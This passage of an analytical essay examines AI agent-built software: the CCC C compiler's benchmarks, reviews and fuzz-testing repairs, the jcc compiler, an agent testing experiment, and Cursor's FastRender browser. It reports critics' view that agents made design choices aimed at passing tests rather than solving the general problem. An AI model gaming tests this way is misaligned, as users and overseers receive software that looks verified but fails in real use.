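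Gnanasekaran counted 7.48 billion instructions when the simulator was compiled with CCC and 2.27 billion when it was compiled with GCC at -O2. CCC's instructions are simple, and the processor completed more of them per cycle, so the CCC build took 2.8 times as long to run rather than 3.3. The two builds' outputs matched exactly on the four machines Gnanasekaran tried. This is encouraging, but it hardly shows the "complete understanding of C semantics" that Gnanasekaran infers, because all four machines ran on the same simulator and three of them stopped within 108 steps.

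Chips and Cheese tested larger programs from SPEC CPU2017, a standard set of programs for comparing processors. The site used GCC and CCC to compile the eight that are written entirely in C, then ran them on recent Intel, AMD and Arm cores. Its article is a parody written as revolutionary propaganda for AI, but the measurements in it are real.

On average, the programs lost more than 70% of their performance with CCC, so they took more than three times as long. The smallest loss was just under 35%, on 505.mcf. The program 500.perlbench, which runs Perl, scored 0.76 on Intel's core, the best of the three cores. A score of 1 is the speed of an old Sun server with 2.1-gigahertz processors, so with CCC the Intel core ran the program more slowly than that server, despite being many years newer. Some programs executed over ten times as many instructions as they did with GCC.

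The slowdown also depended on the processor. The Intel and AMD cores can read back, almost without delay, a value that a program has just written to memory. This avoids much of the delay from CCC's needless copying, but Arm's core can't do it. In a separate test of array access, CCC's code took two extra cycles on the Intel and AMD cores and six or seven on Arm's recent ones.

One of the eight programs, 502.gcc, works when compiled with GCC but crashed when compiled with CCC. It is a version of GCC itself. It crashed every time on Arm's core but finished some runs on x86, where it ran at 23.6% of its normal speed on Intel's core and 27.1% on AMD's. Chips and Cheese gives no cause. CCC may have miscompiled the program, or the program may have run out of stack. Code compiled with CCC uses far more stack than code compiled with GCC. Gnanasekaran found a function that needed 416 bytes with CCC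 and 8 with GCC. A compiler's functions often call themselves many levels deep, and each call takes more of the stack.

The article mentions no crashes in the other seven. These programs are much larger than the cases in most compiler suites. None is named in CCC's list of tested projects, though Perl and the video encoder x264 are popular enough that the agents may have tried them. Seven out of eight is a respectable result for a small sample of programs from outside the agents' main tests, but it is clearly below 99%.

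### Lattner's review of the design

Chris Lattner, who created LLVM and its C compiler, Clang, reviewed CCC's source code and history in *The Claude C Compiler* (2026). He calls CCC a milestone and compares it to what a strong team of undergraduates might build early in a project, before years of refinement.

Lattner was most impressed that the agents kept a large system coherent. An early commit set out the standard structure of a compiler, and later agents extended it without losing the overall design. CCC turns C into an intermediate form, optimizes it, and then generates instructions for each type of processor. The intermediate form would look familiar to anyone who has worked on LLVM. Lattner also praised the design documents that the agents wrote for each main part.

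Carlini deserves some of the credit because he told the agents to use a form in which each variable receives a value only once. Compilers such as LLVM use this form because it simplifies many optimisations. But Carlini did not explain how to build it, so the agents worked out most of the design.

Lattner found nothing new in CCC's design. He thinks agents do well when they can combine known techniques and measure whether the result works, and that there is no such measure for inventing a better kind of compiler. His description of CCC is fair, but lack of novelty is a strange criticism, since Carlini asked for a GCC-compatible C compiler, not a new design.

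He also saw several design choices that seemed aimed at passing tests rather than solving the general problem, a criticism that matters more to anyone who wants to use CCC. He doesn't expect CCC to work well far beyond its test suite, and he thinks the list of reported bugs confirms this.

The fixed list of header folders fits his description closely. It works for the versions of GCC it includes and fails on the next one. The missing error messages fit too, since the tests gave agents little reason to add them. The slow code is a less convincing example. Carlini assigned an agent to make CCC's output faster, and CCC has the usual optimisation steps, but it still uses registers badly. The agents seem to have done a hard part of compiler design poorly, rather than skipped it because no test required it.

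The SPEC results are evidence against the strongest version of Lattner's prediction. If CCC worked only on programs used in its development, most of those eight large programs should have failed to compile or crashed. Building CCC against its tests evidently produced a compiler that also handles a good deal of C outside them. However, the outsiders' programs were nearly all well-established software or short examples, and Regehr's fixes had already shown that CCC could mistranslate a constant as simple as −8u.

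## Random testing of compilers built by agents

Regehr found the −8u bug by giving CCC randomly generated programs, a method called random testing or fuzzing. These programs are long, pointless mixtures of arithmetic, data structures and branches that nobody would write by hand, but they combine features of C in ways that people who write test suites rarely think of. A generator can produce a new one within seconds.

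Regehr's group at the University of Utah produced two well-known generators of C programs, Csmith and YARPGen. Both are used to find miscompilations, in which a compiler reports no error but produces a program that does the wrong thing.

### Programs with only one meaning

The main difficulty is that C leaves the result of many mistakes undefined. If a program adds 1 to the largest number that an int can hold, the C standard allows anything to happen. Two correct compilers can then give different results, so a difference between them does not prove that either has a bug. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) counts 191 kinds of undefined behaviour in the 1999 standard. In another 52 cases, the standard lets the compiler choose between several behaviours. For example, the compiler can evaluate a function's arguments in any order. A useful test program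 must avoid undefined behaviour and print the same result whatever the compiler chooses.

Csmith, which Yang and colleagues introduced in that paper, builds a program like this:

1. It makes up some data types.
2. It writes functions piece by piece, choosing each piece at random from a grammar of C. Its developers tuned the 80 probabilities by hand so that the programs would contain a balanced mix of features.
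3. It analyses each new piece for hazards, such as a pointer to a variable that no longer exists. If it finds one, it throws the piece away and tries again.
4. It adds a main function that runs the code, combines the final values of the global variables into a checksum and prints it.

Csmith can't determine what values the variables will have when the program runs, so it can't rule out every hazard in advance. Instead, it puts most arithmetic inside small functions that check the operands first, and it keeps array indexes in range by taking the remainder after dividing by the array's length.

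*Random Testing for C and C++ Compilers with YARPGen* (Livinskii, Babokin and Regehr, 2020) describes a program generator designed to avoid these checks, because they can hide the patterns that a compiler's optimiser looks for. YARPGen tracks the value of every variable as it writes the program. If a + b would overflow, it writes a − b instead, and if b is zero, it changes a / b to a × b. It can do this because the programs normally contain no loops, so YARPGen can determine which branches will run and in what order. It puts the variables' starting values in a separate file because the compiler could otherwise work out the results in advance and remove most of the code.

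### Where the right answer comes from

Csmith generates random C programs without their expected output, so a tester compiles each program with several compilers, runs the results and compares the checksums they print. If one compiler's checksum differs from the others, that compiler is probably wrong. About 10% of the programs never seem to finish, so the tester also needs a time limit.

This method would fail if compilers tended to make the same mistakes, as the programs in Knight and Leveson's experiment did. But Yang and colleagues had never seen two unrelated compilers give the same wrong answer to a Csmith program. They suggest this is because most bugs arise in a compiler's intermediate form of the code, which differs greatly from one compiler to another.

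YARPGen can determine the correct output of each program it generates and could include that output in the program. Livinskii and colleagues instead compared the outputs from different compilers, because simplifying a failing program usually changes its correct output.

Testers also often compile the same program with and without optimisation and compare the results. This would be useless for CCC, which produces the same code at every optimisation level, so testing it requires another compiler or a program whose correct output is known.

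### From 81 kilobytes to a few lines

Yang and colleagues found the most crashes with programs averaging 81 kilobytes. Such programs are good at exposing bugs but almost useless for explaining them, so testers shrink them automatically. The method is a form of delta debugging, applied to the parts of a single program instead of the files of a kernel:

1. Delete a chunk of the program.
2. Compile what is left with the faulty compiler and a trusted one, and run both versions.
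3. If the outputs still differ, keep the smaller program. If they don't, put the chunk back.
4. When no more large chunks can go, try smaller ones.

The reducer generates smaller versions of the program, and a short script supplied by the user decides whether to keep each one. *Design and Evolution of C-Reduce (Part 1)* credits this idea to an earlier tool called Delta. C-Reduce, a later reducer, also makes changes that depend on the rules of C, such as removing a parameter from a function and from every call to it at the same time. In *Test-Case Reduction for C Compiler Bugs* (2012), Regehr, Chen and colleagues tried several reducers on 98 programs of 37 to 297 kilobytes. In most cases, at least one of their reducers cut the program to less than half a kilobyte.

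A reducer can also introduce undefined behaviour into a test program. Suppose a program sets x to 2 and returns x + 1, and a faulty compiler gets the answer wrong. If the reducer deletes the line that sets x, the program reads a variable with no defined value. If the two compilers still disagree, the script keeps the change, even though the disagreement no longer has anything to do with the bug. Regehr and colleagues call this the most serious problem they faced, and they use extra checks for undefined behaviour to prevent it.

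### The case against fixed suites

Random testing exposed the limits of test suites long before agents wrote compilers. Over three years, Yang and colleagues reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs to the developers of 11 compilers, including GCC and LLVM. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently miscompiled others. GCC's developers considered 25 of the bugs serious enough to delay a release. In 2011, Yang and colleagues concluded that fixed test suites, the main way of testing compilers, were inadequate for quality control.

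Most of these bugs were in code that the suites already ran. When the group added 10,000 random programs to GCC's own suite, the share of GCC's lines that ran rose only from 75.1% to 75.6%. The random programs mainly ran the same lines with different values and in different combinations. This is a good reason to be cautious about coverage figures, including those Stenström used to decide which parts of JustHTML to delete.

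### First results on CCC

A user posted the first results for CCC on its GitHub page. Regehr (2026) summarises them:

| Generator | Programs | Miscompiled | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Csmith | 101 | 14 | 13.9% | 8% to 22% |
| YARPGen | 101 | 5 | 5.0% | 2% to 11% |

The intervals show the range of true miscompilation rates that fit the results, assuming the programs were a random sample of each generator's output. Both intervals are entirely above 1%, the failure rate implied by CCC's 99% pass rate on most test suites, so chance is a poor explanation for the difference.

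However, the random programs are much longer than the small test cases. As a made-up example, suppose each random program contains 1,000 calculations and CCC gets one calculation in 6,600 wrong. CCC would then miscompile about 14% of the random programs, but only 0.3% of test cases with 20 calculations each. The same compiler can therefore score 99% on short tests and 86% on random programs, and neither figure measures how often it will miscompile ordinary software.

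Older compilers are a fairer comparison. Yang and colleagues ran a million Csmith programs through GCC and LLVM releases from the 2000s and 2010. The GCC releases miscompiled between about 0.005% and 0.043% of programs, and the LLVM releases between about 0.0002% and 7.5%. CCC's rate on Csmith programs was hundreds of times higher than any of these GCC releases' rates, and probably somewhat higher than the worst LLVM release's.

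### A number that turns negative

Regehr ran YARPGen and CCC in a loop and used C-Vise, a tool based on C-Reduce, to shrink each program that CCC miscompiled. One of the reduced programs depends on this calculation:

```c
unsigned a = 3357492005;
int b = a / (long)3;
```

The rest of the program uses the exclusive or operation to combine b with a 64-bit variable that starts at zero, then prints the variable. Exclusive or with zero leaves a number unchanged, so the correct output is a divided by three, rounded down.

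The variable a has 32 bits and the long has 64, so the compiler must widen a before dividing. An unsigned number is never negative, so the 32 new bits must all be zeros. For a signed number, the compiler has to copy the top bit into all the new positions, which programmers call sign extension. The top bit of 3,357,492,005 happens to be 1. If a compiler treats a as signed, it gets a negative number:

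| Step | Correct | If a is treated as signed |
|---|---|---|
| Widen a to 64 bits | 3,357,492,005 | −937,475,291 |
| Divide by 3 | 1,119,164,001 | −312,491,763 |
| Print as an unsigned 64-bit number | 1119164001 | 18446744073397059853 |

If a were below 2,147,483,648, its top bit would be 0 and both columns would be the same, so a test that divided 100 by 3 would pass with or without the bug.

Regehr doesn't say what CCC printed or which repair fixed this program. The repair that matches best involves a shortcut for dividing by a constant. The shortcut is valid only for numbers that fit in a signed 32-bit integer, but CCC also used it for larger unsigned numbers. That would give a wrong answer here, though not necessarily the one in the table.

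### Eleven repairs

Regehr isn't a Rust programmer, so he gave each reduced program to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and asked it to fix the bug and add a regression test. Codex had GCC and LLVM as references but no other guidance. After 11 fixes, YARPGen ran overnight without finding another miscompilation.

According to Codex's summaries, nine of the 11 bugs involved converting integers between signed and unsigned or between different sizes. Two of them occurred because CCC looked up how it was storing a number, often in 64 bits, when it needed the number's type in C. In another, CCC could take the wrong branch because it assumed that a conversion hadn't changed a number's value. Converting 256 to an 8-bit number, for example, gives 0 because only the lowest eight bits remain.

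Regehr describes these as mistakes a person might make when writing a C compiler without reading the standard carefully. He does not recall finding a similar bug in GCC, and recalls only one or two in Clang, which his group began testing very early in its development. In a similar example from 2011, the version of GCC that came with Ubuntu Linux 8.04.1 treated a signed 1 as greater than an unsigned 255 at every optimisation level. However, Ubuntu's developers had modified that version heavily, and the original GCC didn't have the bug.

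Human programmers made similar mistakes in CompCert, a C compiler that its developers had largely proved correct. Yang and colleagues found six such bugs in a part that the proof didn't cover. CompCert's main developer then extended the proof to include C's integer conversions. Yang's group tested a later development version for about six years of processor time and found no miscompilations.

In established compilers, random testing finds most of its bugs in the optimiser. Regehr contrasts this with CCC's surface-level bugs, but Codex's summaries attribute seven of the 11 bugs to optimisation steps. Several of these steps replaced a 64-bit calculation with a 32-bit one and mishandled the sign. The seven bugs were much more basic than typical optimiser bugs in established compilers.

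Codex went badly wrong once, when its input was a poorly reduced program with undefined behaviour and there was no real bug to fix. Regehr easily noticed this and discarded the work. He had expected clumsy patches that would make the compiler steadily worse, and was impressed that this didn't happen. But he judged the repairs only by whether they worked, and did not want to understand the code.

### No failures in 200,000 programs

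After the fixes, Regehr ran each generator overnight, for around 200,000 programs each, and found no miscompilations. Suppose that the repaired compiler miscompiles a fraction p of a generator's programs. The chance of seeing no miscompilation in n programs is

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e⁻ⁿᵖ

If np is 3, this chance is about 5%, which is the basis of the 3/n rule for a perfect score. So with 95% confidence

p < 3 / 200,000 = 0.000015

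or 1.5 in 100,000. If a tenth of the Csmith programs never finished and gave no answer, about 180,000 remain and the limit for Csmith rises to 1.7 in 100,000.

The Csmith result is more impressive than the YARPGen result. Regehr found all 11 bugs with YARPGen and stopped when it found no more, so the clean final night was partly due to his choice of when to stop. CCC's failure rate on Csmith programs fell from about 14% to almost zero, even though he had used none of them to guide the repairs. Codex must therefore have fixed general faults in how CCC handles C, not just the cases it was shown.

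The limit applies to Regehr's repaired copy of CCC, not to the compiler that Anthropic published. It covers only programs of the kind that the two generators write, and these leave out much of C:

| | Csmith (2011) | YARPGen (version 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Loops | Yes | Experimental only |
| Function calls | Yes, but no recursion | No |
| Floating-point numbers | No | Experimental only |
| Strings | No | No |
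| Memory requested while running | No | No |

Nearly every large C program uses several of the missing features. The generated programs also don't test CCC's handling of _Atomic, and because they are valid, they can't reveal its missing error messages.

Even within this part of C, bugs can remain after a night of testing finds none. Livinskii and colleagues report that some bugs appear in one program in 100, others in one in 10,000 and some in one in a million. A bug of the last kind has only an 18% chance of appearing in 200,000 programs. Every generator eventually stops finding new bugs in a given compiler, because its programs never reach some parts of the compiler. Csmith had apparently reached this point with GCC and LLVM, but YARPGen then found 83 new bugs in GCC and 62 in LLVM.

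The limit of 1.5 in 100,000 is lower than the miscompilation rate of every GCC release in the 2011 experiment, but this doesn't show that the repaired CCC is more reliable than those releases. Yang and colleagues compiled each program at five optimisation levels, which gave GCC five chances to miscompile it. GCC's optimiser also attempts far more than CCC's.

### Regehr's verdict

Regehr finds CCC impressive in that he thinks many programmers could not write such a capable compiler in six months. He quotes George Necula, who expected to spend two weeks on CIL, a program that reads and analyses C, but was still fixing bugs a year later.

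He also thinks that CCC could have turned out much worse. Agents working against a fixed set of tests might have produced a compiler too specialised to extend to the rest of C, but CCC needed only 11 repairs to handle nearly everything the generators produced. The original agents had left basic mistakes, which another agent could correct without redesigning the compiler. Like the SPEC results, this is evidence against the strongest form of Lattner's criticism.

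However, Regehr writes that people who work on production compilers wouldn't consider CCC even a useful prototype. It hardly optimises, it contained 11 fairly basic bugs, and it surely has more in the parts of C that his generators don't cover. He also points out that language models' training data includes many C compilers. Few if any of these may be in Rust, but models are good at transferring ideas between programming languages.

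### jcc and its fixed set of programs

The final version of jcc passes all 220 cases in c-testsuite, and random testing was part of its development. Huang and colleagues describe how the agents' test harness generated 100 Csmith programs and compared jcc's checksums with Clang's. It then kept the same 100 programs for later runs:

| Run | Passed | Compile error | Miscompiled | Timed out with both compilers |
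|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 61 | 29 | 6 | 4 |
| After repairs | 93 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| Later recheck | 93 | 0 | 0 | 7 |

Most of the early failures were obvious. In 29 cases, jcc stopped with an error when it was deciding which values to keep in the processor's registers. The six miscompilations were more dangerous and involved bit-fields, which let several small numbers share a few bytes of memory, and data packed without the usual gaps. Csmith produces many structures with bit-fields, while the short programs in c-testsuite may seldom use them.

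In the first run, jcc compiled 67 programs that finished in time and miscompiled six of them, or 9%. The 95% interval is about 4% to 18%, which overlaps with CCC's 8% to 22%, so neither compiler was clearly more accurate before repairs, although jcc also refused to compile many programs.

jcc's final score was 93 out of 100, with the right answer for all 93 programs that finished. The other seven also timed out when compiled with Clang, so they can't be used to judge jcc. About 10% of the programs Csmith generates usually never finish, so seven is unsurprising.

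As with any tests that guided repairs, this score is no estimate for new programs. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a compiler has 50 bugs and each affects one program in 500:

| | Bugs left | Failures on the original 100 programs | Failures on new programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before repairs | 50 | About 10% | About 10% |
| After repairs | 41 | 0% | About 8% |

The original 100 programs will reveal only about nine of the 50 bugs. Once the agents fix those, all 100 programs will pass, but the compiler will have barely improved. If a few common bugs had caused all the failures instead, fixing them would have helped with new programs almost as much as with the original ones. The pass rate on the original programs would be 100% in both cases, so it can't show which happened.

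Regehr's test could find bugs that the previous night's programs had missed, because he generated new programs after each repair. Huang and colleagues had good reason to rerun the old programs, to check that later changes had not undone the repairs. The recheck succeeded as a regression test, but they would have needed to generate more programs to estimate jcc's error rate as well. Even 93 successes on new programs would have been consistent with an error rate of about 3%, so a useful estimate would need thousands of programs.

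The separate version of jcc that GLM 5.2 began had no such check. Csmith wasn't installed, and the instruction to reach a 100% pass rate explicitly excluded it. This compiler passed all 220 c-testsuite cases, both before and after other agents continued the work. But the first jcc also had a perfect score on that suite, despite a record of bit-field bugs that only random programs are known to have revealed, so the second compiler's score is weak evidence that it had no similar bugs.

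### Agents as testers

Regehr gave Codex a mature generator, a reducer and two trusted compilers. Most programs that agents write have no equivalent of Csmith, so the agents would have to design the random tests themselves. *PBT-Bench* (Jing, Wang and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a distinct skill and measures it with 100 problems. An agent has to find a rule in a program's documentation, then write a generator precise enough to produce an input that makes the program break that rule.

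An experiment from September 2026 tested whether simply telling agents to use such methods helps. Codex, running GPT-5.6 Sol, had to write a Rust implementation of Zstd, a data compression format. The experimenter compared 26 testing conditions. One had no extra instructions, while others told agents to use fuzzing, differential testing, test-driven development (writing tests before code) or tools for mathematical proof. Four more conditions gave agents a longer guide to testing. Each condition had 80 runs at medium effort and 80 at a higher setting. The outcome was the share of runs whose program passed every hidden test.

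No condition did dramatically better than the rest, and agents with no extra instructions did well above average. Some notable conditions ranked as follows on this measure:

| Condition | Result |
|---|---|
| Short guide written by the experimenter | Highest |
| Random tests of general rules (property-based testing) | Above no instructions |
| "Make no mistakes" | Slightly above no instructions |
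| Fuzzing | Below no instructions |
| Test-driven development | Below average |
| Differential testing | Third lowest |

The exact order isn't reliable, because with 160 runs, chance alone gives a success rate a standard error of up to four percentage points. "Make no mistakes" ranked high even though the agents' behaviour did not visibly change, which suggests that luck had a large effect on the order. The records of what the agents did are more informative than the ranking.

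Agents told to fuzz mostly sent random bytes to their programs. Zstd data has a strict structure, so the programs rejected nearly all of these inputs immediately, without running the rest of their code. Agents generated properly structured random data in only 10 of 160 runs, and they found real bugs in about half of those. The same problem arises in testing compilers, and most of the work in Csmith and YARPGen goes into making random programs valid enough to reach the parts of a compiler where bugs are found.

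Differential testing suffered because the implementations being compared were not independent enough. No agent wrote two complete implementations. In 135 runs, agents compared smaller pieces of code, but they often wrote the same code twice, including the same bug. GCC and Clang were much better references for CCC and jcc because human developers had written them long before the agents started.

Some agents missed bugs they had anticipated. Zstd reads certain data in the reverse of the order in which it was written, and several agents got the order wrong. One agent had identified the order as a risk, worked out the correct behaviour separately and written a test, but the test data was the same forwards and backwards, so the faulty program passed. TinyMonOS's array test missed a bug for a similar reason.

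In the short guide, the experimenter warned agents against several of these habits and told them to choose lopsided examples, generate inputs that would reach interesting code and work out risky results again without looking at the program. Agents rarely followed the last instruction, and their tests were still worse than the experimenter would expect from a person. In the experimenter's other work, agents did better when a person set up a sensible testing structure, reviewed their output and corrected them with a few more sentences.

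## The web browser: what it rendered and what outside readers of the code found

To test CCC, Regehr only had to compare the numbers that two compiled programs printed. A browser's output is harder to check automatically because it is a picture that can change whenever the user clicks or a script runs. Browser developers have already written many of the checks needed in the web-platform-tests suite, but Cursor has not published a score for FastRender. Outsiders have judged the browser by compiling it, opening a few pages and reading its code.

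### What the agents could check

Lin told Willison that agents working for long periods need to know whether their work is correct. FastRender's repository contained the standards for HTML, CSS, JavaScript and the DOM (the tree of objects through which scripts read and change a page), which gave the agents part of this guidance. Many comments in the code cite these standards. But an agent that misreads a passage gets no error message, because a standard can't be run like a test.

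GPT-5.2 can interpret images, so early on agents could check static pages more directly by comparing screenshots with reference pictures. This can reveal a missing border or an overlapping column, but not whether a menu opens, and it covers only pages that have a saved picture. Lin doesn't say how many reference pictures there were.

The Rust compiler rejected code that treated text as a number or used memory the program had already released, but it couldn't check whether the browser drew pages correctly. It also misses some faults that appear only when a program runs. Lin writes that agents could produce memory leaks, or deadlocks, in which parts of a program wait for each other forever. A person would have noticed these, but the agents didn't always, so Cursor had to add tools that let the system recover.

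### No published score

Lin doesn't mention web-platform-tests in his two posts about the browser or in the published highlights of Willison's interview. The README in wilsonzlin's *FastRender*, the project's repository, lists standards-compliant HTML and CSS among the goals and explains how to build the browser, but contains no test results. The agents ran tests of some kind, since a picture of the harness in the interview shows test runs in its activity log. These tests may have included parts of web-platform-tests.

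Without published test results, readers can't tell which parts of the standards FastRender follows, how it compares with other young browser engines, or whether the agents broke older features while adding new ones. The developers of Servo, an independent browser engine written in Rust, publish its test scores over time, so readers can see whether it is improving.

A score would also need a definition. Servo's *WPT Pass Rates* gives two figures, a score and a rate by subtests, both limited to the tests that Servo's developers have enabled. The score is the average of the results for each test, while the subtest rate gives every check the same weight. If an engine passes a test that makes a single check, and 50 of the 100 checks in another test, its score is 75% but its subtest rate is about 50%. A score also has to be reported with the suite's version, because the tests change often. A copy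 of the web-platform-tests repository shows five changes within about two hours.

### The release dispute

Cursor announced the browser on 14 January 2026. Lin showed a video of screenshots and linked to the code, but did not give build instructions or name a version that worked. Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, made a bolder claim on X, writing "We built a browser with GPT-5.2 in Cursor," according to Briefly's *Cursor shows AI agents capable of shoddy code at scale*. He did add that it "kind of works", and the post drew over 6 million views, according to Goldman (2026), in *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI to build*.

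A developer who goes by embedding-shapes tried to compile the code and got 34 errors and 94 warnings. The developer then ran cargo check, a Rust command that looks for compile errors, on each of the last 100 commits, and all of them failed. Two days after the announcement, embedding-shapes (2026) proposed in *Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence* that anything claimed to be a browser should at least compile and display a simple HTML file.

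embedding-shapes also concluded that the browser had seemingly never compiled and that the agents had seemingly never run the compiler. The evidence doesn't stretch that far. At an average of 180 commits an hour, 100 commits take about 33 minutes, and at FastRender's peak rate they take six. The picture of the harness, from a week later, shows agents running cargo check.

The small, steady number of errors that Cursor tolerated can also mean that a program almost never compiles. Suppose agents add errors as fast as they fix them, and the shared code contains five unrelated errors on average. The chance that it contains none at a given moment is e⁻⁵, or about 0.7%. Even if each error disappears after a few commits, as Lin told Willison, the browser will almost never compile. Lin's description can therefore be consistent with the 100 failures. Cursor's mistake was to announce the browser without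 publishing a cleaned-up version.

Lin also said in the interview that the agents' code was "like 99% compilable" (Buntz, 2026, *Cursor is using AI to build the next Cursor while grappling with*). A single compile error stops Rust from producing a program, so code that is 99% compilable may still not produce a browser that can be run.

Cursor's screenshots were probably real, although some commenters suspected that they were faked. A commenter in a Hacker News thread started by embedding-shape, the same critic under a slightly different name, linked to a developer who had got the browser to compile after two hours of repairs. It could then load pages, though some took a minute.

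Wilson Lin replied on Hacker News that he had merged a newer snapshot of the system's work, which fixed the build. He acknowledged that the harness could leave the code incomplete, but said it did converge. Within hours, a user confirmed that the latest version compiled on a Mac, though they couldn't get it to display the Apple page from Cursor's video.

It is unclear who made the repair. embedding-shape noticed that the names and email addresses on the commits changed around that time, and suspected that people had patched the code by hand. Lin's wording implies that the agents did it. The commit history doesn't show who wrote the code, because a person can commit an agent's work under their own name.

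By 19 January the README had build instructions. Willison followed them on a Mac and got a working browser window. Google's home page looked mostly right, except that the buttons had the wrong style and a huge plus sign floated near one of them. On Willison's blog, the browser repeated a closing quotation mark several times. The name on the browser's tab was garbled. Willison had expected a browser of about this quality by 2029 and was very surprised to see one so early.

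In the interview four days later, Lin showed GitHub, Wikipedia and CNN in FastRender. Willison found all three usable but a little slow, and Buntz noticed black boxes on the CNN page where pictures or videos should have been. An agent had switched JavaScript off, so the pages tested only HTML and CSS. FastRender would have shown little of the many modern sites that use JavaScript to build most of the page.

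These trials show that FastRender could render at least five well-known sites readably. They are a poor basis for estimating how it would do on other sites, because Lin chose three of the five for a demonstration. Jonas Nelle, an engineer at Cursor, acknowledged the browser's limits, telling Goldman that he "wouldn't download it and delete Chrome today".

### How much was from scratch

Truell described the engine as written from scratch in Rust and listed six parts. Readers of the repository found outside code connected with all six:

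| Part on Truell's list | Outside code | What the agents were writing |
|---|---|---|
| Reading HTML | html5ever | The page's tree of objects |
| CSS rules | cssparser, selectors | The cascade, which decides which rule wins |
| Layout | Taffy | Lines of text, blocks and tables |
| Text shaping (choosing and placing letter shapes) | HarfBuzz | The rest of the text system |
| Painting | A version of Skia; resvg for SVG images | The code that decides what to draw |
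| JavaScript | QuickJS | A separate engine |

The browser also used egui and wgpu for its window and graphics, and tungstenite for WebSocket connections, which keep a page in contact with a server.

html5ever, cssparser and selectors all come from the Servo project, so several critics called FastRender a wrapper around Servo. They were wrong. Servo's developers publish these components separately, and a program can use them without using Servo's layout or drawing code. One commenter who looked beyond the list of libraries found that FastRender used Servo's code only for splitting HTML into tags, matching CSS selectors and some basic data structures. Willison argued that obvious drawing faults also showed that FastRender wasn't just wrapping an existing engine. That is weaker evidence, since a badly connected engine can draw badly too. But Gregory Terzian, a Servo maintainer and one of FastRender's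 harshest critics, agreed after reading the code that it was neither just connected libraries nor a copy of an existing engine.

Taffy was more essential to the browser. It calculates positions for flexbox and grid, two CSS methods that most modern sites use to arrange columns and menus. Lin told Willison that the agents had added it before the project was a full browser. The agents copied Taffy's source code into the repository and kept changing it there.

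FastRender had two JavaScript engines, its own and QuickJS, which an agent had brought in as a stopgap. Lin said the project's own engine was being developed inside a copy of ecma-rs, his personal JavaScript parser.

Lin blamed his instructions for not specifying which parts the agents had to write themselves. On Hacker News he suggested allowing any library that other major browsers use, such as HarfBuzz or Skia. This is a reasonable rule. Ladybird, a new browser with its own layout and JavaScript engines, also relies on both, as Willison notes in *120 posts tagged "rust"*. Lin's rule would also allow cssparser and selectors, which Firefox uses, but not Taffy or QuickJS, which no major browser uses.

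Lin writes that the list of forbidden libraries corrected the problem in a later run. He doesn't give the list or describe what the resulting browser could display. Removing Taffy may make a browser worse at first, so it would have been useful to know how well the agents' own grid layout worked.

Estimates of FastRender's size differ widely, partly because of the copied libraries. Lin put it at more than a million lines, Willison at about 1.6 million and Truell at more than 3 million. Buntz counted 3.16 million lines in 5,732 Rust files, including outside libraries, test files and the agents' working notes. Red Hot Cyber reported that Oliver Medhurst, a former Mozilla employee, called the code bloated because Ladybird and Servo do much more with about a million lines each.

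### A fault that a screenshot can't show

Buntz reports that Terzian called FastRender's code "a tangle of spaghetti" and the engine "a uniquely bad design". Posting on Hacker News as polyglotfacto, Terzian gave the example of the loop that decides when the browser runs scripts and when it draws the page.

A browser runs a page's scripts as a series of tasks, such as responding to a click. During a task, a script can put off small jobs, called microtasks, until the task ends. The browser must run all of them before it starts the next task, a step the HTML standard calls a microtask checkpoint. A script can also use the function requestAnimationFrame to run code just before the browser next draws the page.

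According to a comment in FastRender's code, the browser draws the page after a task and its checkpoint, and the requestAnimationFrame code doesn't run as a normal task. Terzian objected that the standard treats drawing as a task too, so another checkpoint has to follow:

| | Order of steps |
|---|---|
| FastRender's comment | Task, checkpoint, drawing, next task |
| HTML standard | Task, checkpoint, drawing, checkpoint, next task |

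If a browser leaves out the last checkpoint, a microtask from the drawing step may run after the user's next click instead of before it. A shopping page might then handle the click using an old price. The page would look normal in a screenshot and the Rust code would still compile, but a test that records the order in which scripts run could catch the mistake.

Older versions of the HTML standard described drawing as a step that follows a task and its checkpoint, so the agent may have relied on what the model learned in training rather than on the copy of the standard in the repository. Its comment nevertheless cites the standard.

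Terzian thinks Cursor's approach can never produce a working browser. Terzian describes an alternative in which people who know the web standards design the architecture, and an expert periodically reviews an agent's work on a single feature, such as grid layout. In Terzian's view, an agent acting as judge can't replace that expert. Lin's own account supports part of this criticism, because he says the first version's architecture could not have grown into a full browser.

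CCC is a partial counterexample to Terzian's broader claim that unsupervised AI can't write any complex software and produces only chaos. Carlini left nearly all the programming to agents, and Lattner found the design coherent. But Carlini supplied tests throughout and specified parts of the design. FastRender's agents had fewer tests and less design guidance. The browser's scripting system was also still switched off, so Terzian was judging its least finished part.

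### Ratings for maintainability and architecture

Software Improvement Group's *We analyzed the code of Cursor's AI-built browser FastRender* (2026) gives the browser 1.3 out of 5 stars for maintainability and 2.1 for architecture. The software consultancy produced both ratings with Sigrid, a tool it sells and advertises at the end of the article.

Sigrid doesn't run the program. It analyses the source code and compares the measurements with those of many other systems:

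- The maintainability rating estimates how easily developers can understand, change and test the code. The firm based it on ISO 25010, an international standard for software quality, and aims for four stars in new systems. A score of 1.3 puts FastRender among the 5% of systems that are hardest to maintain. The firm estimates that a change would take about four times as long as in a four-star system.
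- The architecture rating estimates how easily developers can work on one component, or replace it, without affecting the others. Its measurements include how strongly components depend on each other. FastRender scored below the market average.

Neither rating measures whether the browser displays pages correctly, and the firm says it did not try to run conformance tests. A browser that follows every standard could still get one star if its code is tangled.

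The low score still matters for an unfinished browser, because agents or people would have to change the code many times to complete it. Splitting the browser into separate packages, as the agents did in Lin's later run, should improve the architecture rating, but the firm doesn't say which version it rated. The estimate that changes take four times as long comes from experience with human developers and may not apply to agents.

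The firm also estimates that human developers would have needed 110 person-years to write the code. It puts the code at more than 3 million lines, close to Buntz's total, which includes outside libraries. If the estimate covers all of those lines and the agents wrote 1.6 million of them, the agents' share would be about 56 person-years. That is probably still too high, because it counts every line as useful work and the firm rates the code so poorly.

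### One person, one agent and three days

embedding-shapes was annoyed enough by FastRender to build a rival. The rules were to take three days in total, use no outside Rust libraries, and support Linux, Windows and macOS. The operating system's own libraries could draw text and pictures. According to embedding-shape, in *One Human + One Agent = One Browser From Scratch in 20K LOC*, the result has about 20,000 lines, of which some 6,000 handle Windows and macOS.

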